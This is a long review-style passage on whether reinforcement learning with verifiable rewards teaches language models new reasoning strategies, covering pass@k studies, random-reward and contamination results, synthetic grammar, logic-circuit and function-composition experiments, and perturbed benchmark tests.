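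The paper contrasts RLVR with distillation, in which one model learns to predict text written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, so small models can learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before. But DeepSeek-R1 is nearly a hundred times larger and had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a small model learns more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own attempts, but it doesn't show whether the stronger model learned anything new from reinforcement learning.

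### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had trained on a large amount of mathematics. Rewarding its responses at random raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

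*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with similar results. Random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained only slightly. The base models did much worse on questions in Qwen's official chat format, so testing a model that way before training understates its ability, and part of the apparent improvement may come from the model getting used to the format.

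Clipping may explain why the upward and downward pushes from random rewards don't cancel out on average. It is a safeguard in GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.9 would no longer be pushed down once it fell below 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits how far the probabilities of likely tokens fall but not how far they rise, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that meant reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well.

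A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in its training text. According to the review, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the whole explanation, because its training problems don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The model could still have seen the test problems. The paper also argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the outputs are. The review mentions a third view, that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and the starting model's strength decides the outcome, since some models outside the Qwen family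 gain too. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained OLMo 2 for 500 steps on prompts of random tokens instead of real problems, rewarding its responses by coin toss. Its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest using such training to measure what a model can already do, because the rewards don't indicate which answers are right.

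If rewarding answers at random can produce most of a gain, the gain is not evidence that the model learned to solve problems from the reward. This undermines many early reports of RLVR's success, which relied on Qwen models and older benchmarks. It also weakens the case that sharpening is a general law, because Yue and colleagues used mostly the same family of models and some of the same benchmarks. A base model that has memorised a solution will probably produce it at least once in 128 attempts.

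### Right answers from faulty reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess this way, but a base model's score at large k could still include many lucky answers.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. They took the GSM8K problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every chain of thought that had ended in a correct answer. The base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They did the same for AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had a correct chain of thought for five of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained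 model for four of six.

Such checks are hard to do well. For example, Yue and colleagues print as correct one of the base model's responses to a problem about a town of 900 people and four kinds of possessions. The model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model arrives at the correct answer, 73. A reader might reasonably accept this response because the method is right, but the model reached the answer partly by luck.

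In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that lucky answers explain much of the crossing. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to check each one several times, and read some of the hardest cases themselves.

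The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024, with the largest gap on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model also soon found properly reasoned solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The researchers suggest that Minerva differs too much from the trained model's training problems, which were all mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

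They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Training makes correct reasoning more frequent as long as it reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. This condition is the same as a task-advantage ratio above 1 in the analysis by Barzilai and colleagues.

This argument is compatible with sharpening, because it shows that training increases the share of correct reasoning among the model's sampled responses, so the model must already produce some. The CoT-Pass@K results are more of a problem for the filter view, because they suggest that the base model often has no sound solution for training to reinforce, even when it finds the right answer. But that conclusion depends on the judge, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which may accept the long, explicit reasoning that RLVR produces more readily than a base model's terser solutions. Wen, Liu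 and colleagues also count incomplete reasoning as incorrect.

Training on checked answers also did not remove the faulty reasoning. When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the model soon answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those responses still contained flawed steps.

### Solutions gained and lost

Defenders of RLVR also object that researchers stopped training too soon. The ProRL paper suggested that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and ended before the model could explore. ProRL, a method for long training runs, trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on several kinds of problem and periodically resets the reference model, as DeepSeek did. The paper reported that long training produced new reasoning strategies.

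*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim. Four of its authors had also worked on ProRL. They compared models problem by problem, because an average can stay the same even when the set of solved problems changes considerably. In one comparison, the models before and after training each solved 12 problems, but only 10 were the same. They allowed most models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the benchmark, and allowed OLMo 2 256 attempts.

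| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Share of unsolved problems gained | Share of solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

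For all eight trained models that Wu and colleagues examined, the problems that only the original model solved outnumbered those that only the trained model solved. For ProRL, the ratio was more than three to one. The leash in the paper's title refers to this result, that training makes a model more reliable but keeps it close to what it could already do.

However, the starting models in the first three rows had already solved at least three quarters of the problems, so they had more to lose than to gain. The last two columns account for this with rates calculated from the counts. Of the eight models, only the two versions of ProRL lost solved problems at a higher rate than they gained unsolved ones. Still, the trained models had become far more accurate on a single attempt, so one might have hoped for very few losses.

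Some of the turnover is also due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. If two identical models each made that many attempts, one would solve the problem and the other wouldn't in nearly half of such cases. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain ProRL's result.

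The results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL initially solved 28% and its starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, including a larger graph-colouring task, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts Wu and colleagues allowed. Prolonged training therefore expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some tasks, mostly outside mathematics. ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so many of the mathematical gains may have come before the reward training began.

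Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems in two ways, by imitating written solutions and by RLVR. On the Minerva benchmark, the RLVR model solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for the imitation model. With 256 attempts, the imitation model solved 67% and the RLVR model 55%. Across six benchmarks, imitation maintained or extended the range of problems the base model could solve, while RLVR narrowed it on four.

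### Whether shrinkage and expansion are stages

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that each camp is right about a different phase of training. In their analysis, the average push on an option is proportional to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

Suppose a model chooses among three methods for a problem and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It chooses a familiar method that works half the time with probability 50%, a useless method with probability 49.9%, and an excellent method that always works with probability 0.1%. The average reward is 0.251. Training pushes each method up or down by its probability times the difference between its own average reward and the overall average. The push on the familiar method is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.251), or about 0.12, while the push on the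 excellent one is 0.001 × (1 − 0.251), or about 0.0007. Early training therefore mostly replaces the useless method with the familiar one, and the range of problems the model can solve may shrink. Once the useless method is rarer than the excellent one, the average reward rises above 0.5. The familiar method is then below average, so training starts to push it down and keeps pushing the excellent one up.

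The second phase begins only if the model still occasionally samples the excellent method. With sixteen attempts per question, a method with a probability of 0.1% turns up in about one in 63 groups of attempts, and it may become even rarer during the first phase. Yao, Yu and colleagues therefore suggest learning only from the attempts that did worse than their group's average. In their experiments, this improved accuracy while keeping most of the base model's variety.

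Results from real training runs don't clearly follow this order. In the run by Yue and colleagues, reach kept falling up to the last measurement. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the opposite of the predicted order on AIME 2025 and Minerva, where the model solved more problems partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end. Both results could fit the theory if the runs were too short, but allowing that explanation makes the theory hard to refute.

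*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, and the drop tended to be larger the easier the problems were. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts also became solvable during training. This result needs the same caution as the 128 failures in the study by Wang, Li and colleagues. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts can easily fail all 256, and then has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 without any training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also places the losses in problems that the base model solves only occasionally,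 like problem B in the worked example.

### A curriculum with a little help

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and those are the problems on which it most needs to improve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this by giving the model a few solutions. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to measure how hard it was for that model. Then they chose ten problems that the model solved only after about 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve within 256. They trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to these twenty problems, then used ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole process three times.

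The tests covered five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Using RLVR as part of a larger recipe raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that such a recipe can enable a model to solve a wider range of problems than before.

It is weaker evidence about what rewards can do by themselves, because about sixty of the solutions came from a teacher. Those solutions can't have contained the answers to the test problems the models newly solved, but they may have shown the models a better way of working, such as checking each step or trying several approaches. Reinforcement learning could then have turned that way of working from a rare habit into a reliable one.

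### What pass@k leaves out

A solution that a model finds once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. In these experiments, a program uses an answer key to pick out the correct response immediately. A student or an engineer without a key would have to read a thousand responses, most of them wrong. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either, because any mistake that appears twice would be chosen over a correct answer that appears once. For them, a model that goes from solving a problem in 0.1% of attempts to 90% has become able to solve it, whatever pass@1,000 was before. Rare solutions are more valuable in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can sort through thousands of attempts quickly.

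Allowing more attempts makes a model's rare successes more likely to show up, but it also gives the base model more chances to get the right answer by luck.

To get past these limits, researchers have looked inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was negligible early in training and clear by the end, and it interprets them as reasoning behaviours that RLVR built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about arithmetic, finding that training changed the model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representation of errors. The two studies examined different things, so both could be right. A feature with no measurable link to reasoning at first may still have existed in the base model for some other purpose.

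Most of the pass@k comparisons also used small open models and short training. Yue and colleagues' own run used a model with 7 billion parameters and fewer than half a million responses, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and learned from 5.3 million responses. Wu and colleagues found that models with 14 billion parameters lost about 1% of the problems they could solve before training, compared with nearly 7% for ProRL, which has 1.5 billion. These models were also trained in different ways, so size may not be the reason. The largest commercial models may lose less than the small ones, or gain more.

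Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, and Alibaba has not disclosed exactly what data it trained them on. If one of these models solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before any reward training, it may have worked out the solution or reproduced one from the web, and pass@k scores both cases the same.

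## Experiments where everything the model was taught is known

Researchers can show that reward training gave a model a new strategy only if they know the model didn't already have it. Outsiders can't know this about Qwen or Llama because they can't search the training text to check whether a strategy was absent or only rare. Several research groups have therefore invented small tasks and taught models the rules.

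The studies differ in how much of the model's training they control. One trains a model from scratch on text that the researchers generated line by line. Others start with an ordinary pretrained model and teach it made-up operations, so they control what it is taught about the task but not the general habits it learned earlier, such as carrying the result of one step into the next. A few use standard mathematics or programming exercises and control only the later training.

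### A grammar in which long solutions don't fit

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial language of 20 letters. Each rule pairs one letter with a string of two to six letters. The letter can expand into the string, and the string can contract into the letter. Their grammar includes these four rules:

- b ↔ sqjg
- s ↔ bb
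- q ↔ imr
- j ↔ gd

A small transformer learned to predict random chains of such moves. The chains had no goal. Each line applied exactly one rule and gave the current word, the move and the new word.

For reward training, the researchers gave the model a word and a target letter, and it had to contract the word to that letter. Reducing bbimrgdg to b takes four lines at one rule per line:

1. bbimrgdg → bbqgdg (imr becomes q)
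2. bbqgdg → bbqjg (gd becomes j)
3. bbqjg → sqjg (bb becomes s)
4. sqjg → b

The model could write at most 256 tokens. In the easiest group of problems, a solution with one rule per line fits within that limit. In each harder group, such a solution is too long by more steps. If the limit allowed only three lines for the example above, the model would have to combine contractions. Its steps fall into four kinds:

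| Kind of step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | bb becomes s |
| Macro | Does several contractions in one line, where each depends on the one before | bbqjg becomes b, skipping sqjg |
| Parallel | Does several independent contractions in one line | imr becomes q and gd becomes j |
| Spurious | Makes a replacement that the rules don't allow | gdg becomes j |

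The reward was 1 if the lines followed the format, each line started from the word that ended the previous one, and the last line ended in the target letter. A solution could earn the full reward even if its steps broke the grammar.

The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each line the model wrote and see how this happened. The model first became more reliable at primitive steps. Then it began to produce valid macro and parallel steps, which it reused until it had a stable set. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to chunking in chess, where experts learn to see several pieces as one unit.

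The hard problems are hard because of the token limit. With more tokens, the base model could perhaps have solved many of them one rule at a time, so the experiment is better evidence that the model learned a new procedure than that it became able to solve new problems. During training, the sampler considered only the five most likely tokens at each step, so training could reinforce a shortcut only once each of its tokens was among the model's top five.

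### Why learning from failures made a difference

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own successful attempts, is the closest thing in practice to a filter. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared it with GRPO on the same prompts, and both methods used four attempts per prompt and the same KL penalty. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early on, then levelled off. The resulting model produced plenty of steps absent from the base model's training, but many of them were spurious.

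Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, and two succeed. Both successes use a valid shortcut that neither failure uses, while a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1. The advantages for the shortcut add up to 2, so training makes it more likely. Those for the spurious step add up to 1 − 2 = −1, so training makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning instead discards the failures and trains the model to imitate both successes, including the one with the spurious step.

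More generally, if n of G attempts succeed, and a kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO strengthens that step when

$$\frac{k^+}{n} > \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Rejection fine-tuning never uses the right-hand side. This argument ignores several details of the algorithm. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ in practice because training uses small groups and repeatedly imitates the accepted solutions, including any useless steps they contain.

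The comparison is evidence against taking the word "filter" literally. A filter on the base model's outputs would keep every accepted solution, including those with spurious steps. In the two hardest groups it would have kept nothing, because the base model produced no accepted solution in 1,024 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning repeats the filtering as the model changes, but it still stopped improving. GRPO also learns only from the model's own samples, so each update is still a kind of selection. But it learns from rejected attempts too, and many rounds of it produced procedures that the base model almost never wrote.

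### What the base model had to supply

Reward training built these procedures from only some starting points. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the base model's training text favoured contractions over expansions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, a neutral generator contracts it a quarter of the time, while a generator with the default contraction weight of 4 contracts it four times out of seven. A higher weight makes contractions more common and more likely to follow one another.

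Models trained on low-weight text never reliably developed macro or parallel steps. The researchers then made a control text with as many contractions overall as a weight-2 text, but with fewer of them in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like one trained on weight-1 text. The base model therefore needed to have seen contractions follow one another, as well as knowing the individual rules, so that there were sequences for reward training to compress.

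This is a fairly precise version of the claim that a base model has the component skills and reward training combines them. It partly supports the filter view, because a model with the wrong habits gained little from the same reward.

### The same test on a larger model

In the grammar, a macro step is always the same string of letters, so the model might just have memorised a list of replacements that had earned rewards. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar experiment with circuits of logic gates on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger.

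An XOR gate outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B XOR B is therefore always false, and A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. Removing one gate per line takes two lines, while a macro removes both gates in one. Since Qwen's training data surely covered XOR, the researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens. They taught the model what the tokens did and how to remove a single gate, but showed it none of the macros they later analysed. They also drew new variable names for every circuit, so that no macro recurred as the same string.

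With a limit of 128 tokens, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose solutions fit within the limit when written one gate at a time, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After training with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly difficult groups of 40, with 16 attempts per circuit. The researchers checked every line of these solutions with exact logic and found no invalid steps. Every successful solution to a longer circuit used at least one valid macro.

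| Simplification | Did reward training require it? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| A XOR (B XOR B) → A | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| A AND (B XOR NOT B) → A | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| A OR (B XOR B) → A | No | 7 of 9 |
| (A AND B) OR A → A | No | 0 of 11 |

The model had learned operations that work with any variables, and it extended them to a third case it had never needed. That case has the same structure as the two it had practised, because the inner expression always has the same value. The last simplification works differently, and the model never used it.

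Qwen may have connected the disguised gates to logic it had read about elsewhere. The bottom row of the table is some evidence against this, since (A AND B) OR A → A is a textbook law and a model drawing on textbooks should have found it. The success rates also fall steeply, and in the hardest group, where the model had to save four lines, it still failed on nine circuits out of ten.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

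Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether a model that knows two operations can learn from rewards to apply one after the other. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aabbc" into "abc", and func_15 puts each letter in angled quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 turns "aabbc" into "«a»«b»«c»".

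The model, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned the single functions by rejection fine-tuning. The prompts included each function's code while the model produced solutions, but the researchers removed the code before training on those solutions, so the model had to remember what each function, such as func_16, does. They then trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that were not used in this second stage. Level 1 means a single function, Level 2 means one function applied to the result of another, and so on.

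| Second stage of training | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If it could also chain them, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9). It solved less than a quarter, so errors on single functions can't be the main reason it failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the responses to Level 3 problems and found that this copy and the one that had imitated successful solutions to pairs mostly ignored or misread the nesting. The copy that had practised pairs with GRPO never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

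GRPO on pairs also helped with deeper nesting than the pairs rewarded in training, raising accuracy on Level 4 from 1% to about 15%. Training on a mixture of single functions and pairs gave similar results. Yuan and colleagues used the model trained on this mixture to repeat the comparison by number of attempts. At Levels 1 and 2, the gap between the trained model and its starting point shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. At Level 5, the gap grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that many benchmarks hide gains of this kind by mixing problems the base model can already solve with ones it can't.

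The ability to compose functions carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by rejection fine-tuning solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Rewarding it for string problems that included pairs of functions raised its success rate to 35%, although it got no rewards for Countdown. Rewarding it for single string functions raised the rate only to about 20%. A model that had practised pairs but had never learned the Countdown skills failed completely.

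Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama's original training may already have taught it to compose functions. The made-up names hide what each function does, but Llama's training data will have included plenty of code in which one function takes another's output. Before reward training, Llama already answered about 5% of Level 3 problems correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewards can turn a rare and unreliable behavior into a general one, but weaker evidence that they can create the behavior.

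*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) later used the same string task to vary which single functions and which combinations the model was trained on at each stage. It reports that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training substantially improved results on unseen combinations at different depths.

### When composition did not appear

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) got a different result with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around at 11. Each problem gives the numbers new random labels, so the model can't rely on memorised sums. Written with ordinary numbers, an evaluation problem might be "start with 7, add 3, multiply by 4", which gives 40, or 7 after wrapping around. An inversion problem gives the steps and the result and asks for the starting number.

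The natural strategy is to work forward on an evaluation problem and to undo the steps from the end on an inversion problem. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to use one of these strategies, or a random mixture of both, on problems of two to five steps. Then they trained it with GRPO and tested it on problems of six to nine steps.

| Strategy taught | Problem type | Before GRPO | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
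|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

The model taught both strategies soon learned which one suited each type of problem, but a model taught only one never learned the other. With eleven possible answers, guessing is right about 9% of the time, so the forward-only model's 11% on inversion was probably mostly luck. Rewarding lucky guesses doesn't reinforce a method that would solve more problems. The backward-only model rose from 39% to 96% on inversion by getting better at the strategy it already had, and this required problems harder than the earlier examples.

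Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained several problems together, so that each answer became an input to the next part. GRPO greatly improved the model's results on chains of three to five parts when the supervised examples had included chains of two. When the examples had included only separate problems, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts. They conclude that in their setting, reward training extends composition but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

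Yuan and colleagues started reward training with pairs, the simplest combination, which their model could already solve sometimes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts, some with two steps each. They sampled attempts in groups of eight. A model that succeeds 5% of the time gets at least one success in a third of such groups, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets one in fewer than 1% of them. The model without any examples of chains may therefore have had almost no successes to learn from. Adding two-part chains to the reward training would test this explanation. Other differences could matter too. The Qwen model had less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

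### Problems that need a different strategy

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used more ordinary mathematics, generating problems and their answers from 40 templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about a thousand problems at a time, then changed the test problems in three ways.

Some test problems were harder versions of the training problems, and the gains on these were uneven. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points above it. On geometry problems, it rose by 31 points at the trained difficulty and by 8 points above it. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the highest difficulty level stayed at 3% even after the model was trained on the four levels below.

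Other test problems required two skills that the model had practised separately. After training, accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems usually improved little or not at all. It rose more for two pairs of closely related skills, by 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill in these pairs with a similar one mostly removed the gain.

The third kind of problem looked familiar but needed a new strategy. In training, for example, the model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's by working through the cases. In the test, it has n − 1 copies each of three letters and must count the words of length n. Working through the cases would take far too long, but all 3ⁿ words are possible except the three that repeat a single letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. In most settings, accuracy on such problems stayed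 near zero after training. Accuracy in one setting rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on the simpler problems. In another setting, about the rank of a matrix, the base model solved 70% of the new-strategy problems before training, and training on the familiar kind lowered its accuracy by 30 points.

The drop is good evidence that rewards can entrench a method. The near-zero scores are harder to interpret, because the old strategy worked on every training problem and the model was never rewarded for finding a better one. They show that new strategies don't appear as a by-product of practising old ones, but not whether a model could learn such a strategy from rewards on problems that require it. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about Sun and colleagues' combined problems, which were also absent from the reward training.

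### Practising parts and practising wholes

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this point directly by training two copies of a model with GRPO for the same number of updates. One copy practised single operations on data structures, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. The other practised sequences of operations, such as making that insertion, deleting position 0, and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

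Practising single operations helped models with those operations but did little for sequences, whereas practising sequences improved both. This pattern held for models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. It was weakest for sequences that repeated one operation, stronger for those that mixed insertions and deletions, and strongest on a task that required models to work out several branches and then merge the results. On that task, models did the individual steps almost perfectly, but practising those steps left accuracy on the whole task close to zero for larger problems.

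Part of this advantage may come from extra practice, because a sequence contains several operations and the two copies trained for the same number of updates. Extra practice wouldn't explain the advantage on the merging task, where there was almost nothing left to learn about the individual steps.

He and colleagues also compared GRPO with imitation of worked solutions written by a program. Imitation did well on problems of the size used in training but much worse on larger ones, where GRPO's performance fell less. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, this kind of imitation learns only from correct solutions, so copied errors can't explain why it did poorly on larger problems.

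In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) grouped the expressions that models wrote for Countdown by shape. (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) is balanced, because each side of the multiplication is a smaller problem, while 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)) leans to the right, because the other operations are all nested on that side. After reward training, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised and used shapes absent from training, which suggests that they were reusing solutions to smaller problems. They mastered balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on those that lean to the right. This may be partly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

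### Which conditions decide the result

The studies disagree less once one separates what the model knew from what earned it rewards:

| Study and condition | Combined examples supplied before rewards | Problems rewarded | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | None | Single functions | Near zero from three functions on |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | None | Two functions | About 30% with three functions |
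| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, separate problems | None | Chains of 3–5 parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with chains | Chains of 2 parts | Chains of 3–5 parts | Large gain |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Separate skills | Mostly little or no gain |
| He and colleagues, single operations | None | Single operations | Little gain |
| He and colleagues, sequences | None | Sequences | Large gain |
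| Abdulsalam and colleagues, circuits | None | Circuits from easy to hard | 57 of 160 longer circuits solved |

The model must already have the component skills. Practice at composing strings didn't help on Countdown if the model lacked the Countdown skills, and in the grammar experiment even knowing every rule wasn't enough unless the model had also seen contractions in a row.

Rewarding separate skills never reliably produced the ability to combine them. Models need training on combinations, but this can be reward training without worked examples. "None" in the table means only that the researchers supplied no examples. Every model listed had also been trained on ordinary text and code, in which people often combine steps.

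Difficulty also has to rise gradually enough for the model to succeed sometimes. In the ten-step example, practice on short problems makes a nearly impossible long one solvable. The contrast between pairs and longer chains and the divisor problems that stayed at 3% are consistent with this. Problems can also be too easy, as the results for two to five steps show. None of these studies varied all three conditions within one task, so the explanation rests on comparing experiments that also differ in model, size and training method.

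### How far small tasks can be generalised

Although its task is small, the grammar experiment refutes the claim that rewarding final answers can only make complete solutions more frequent, since one counterexample is enough. It can't show how often rewards do more than that when a commercial model is trained on mathematics or programming.

Negative results carry over less well to larger models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed to find backward reasoning in at most a thousand updates, which is weak evidence about what a model with hundreds of times the computing power would do. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite ProRL's long training runs as a setting where new capabilities seem to emerge, and they consider how this happens to be perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

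Artificial tasks are also built from a known list of separate skills. Yuan and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because nobody can say where one skill ends and the next begins in a proof or a large program. Large models have probably seen most common skills, and many combinations of them, in their training text, so the conditions for composition may hold more often for them than for the models in these experiments. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every problem in advance, so they could easily reward only correct answers.

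## Altered problems and the inner workings of models

Researchers have tested whether models work out answers or recall them by changing familiar problems without changing the method needed to solve them, and by looking inside networks for the calculation itself.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They filled each template 50 times with different names and numbers and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The hardest version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, which lowers the total to $18.

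| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
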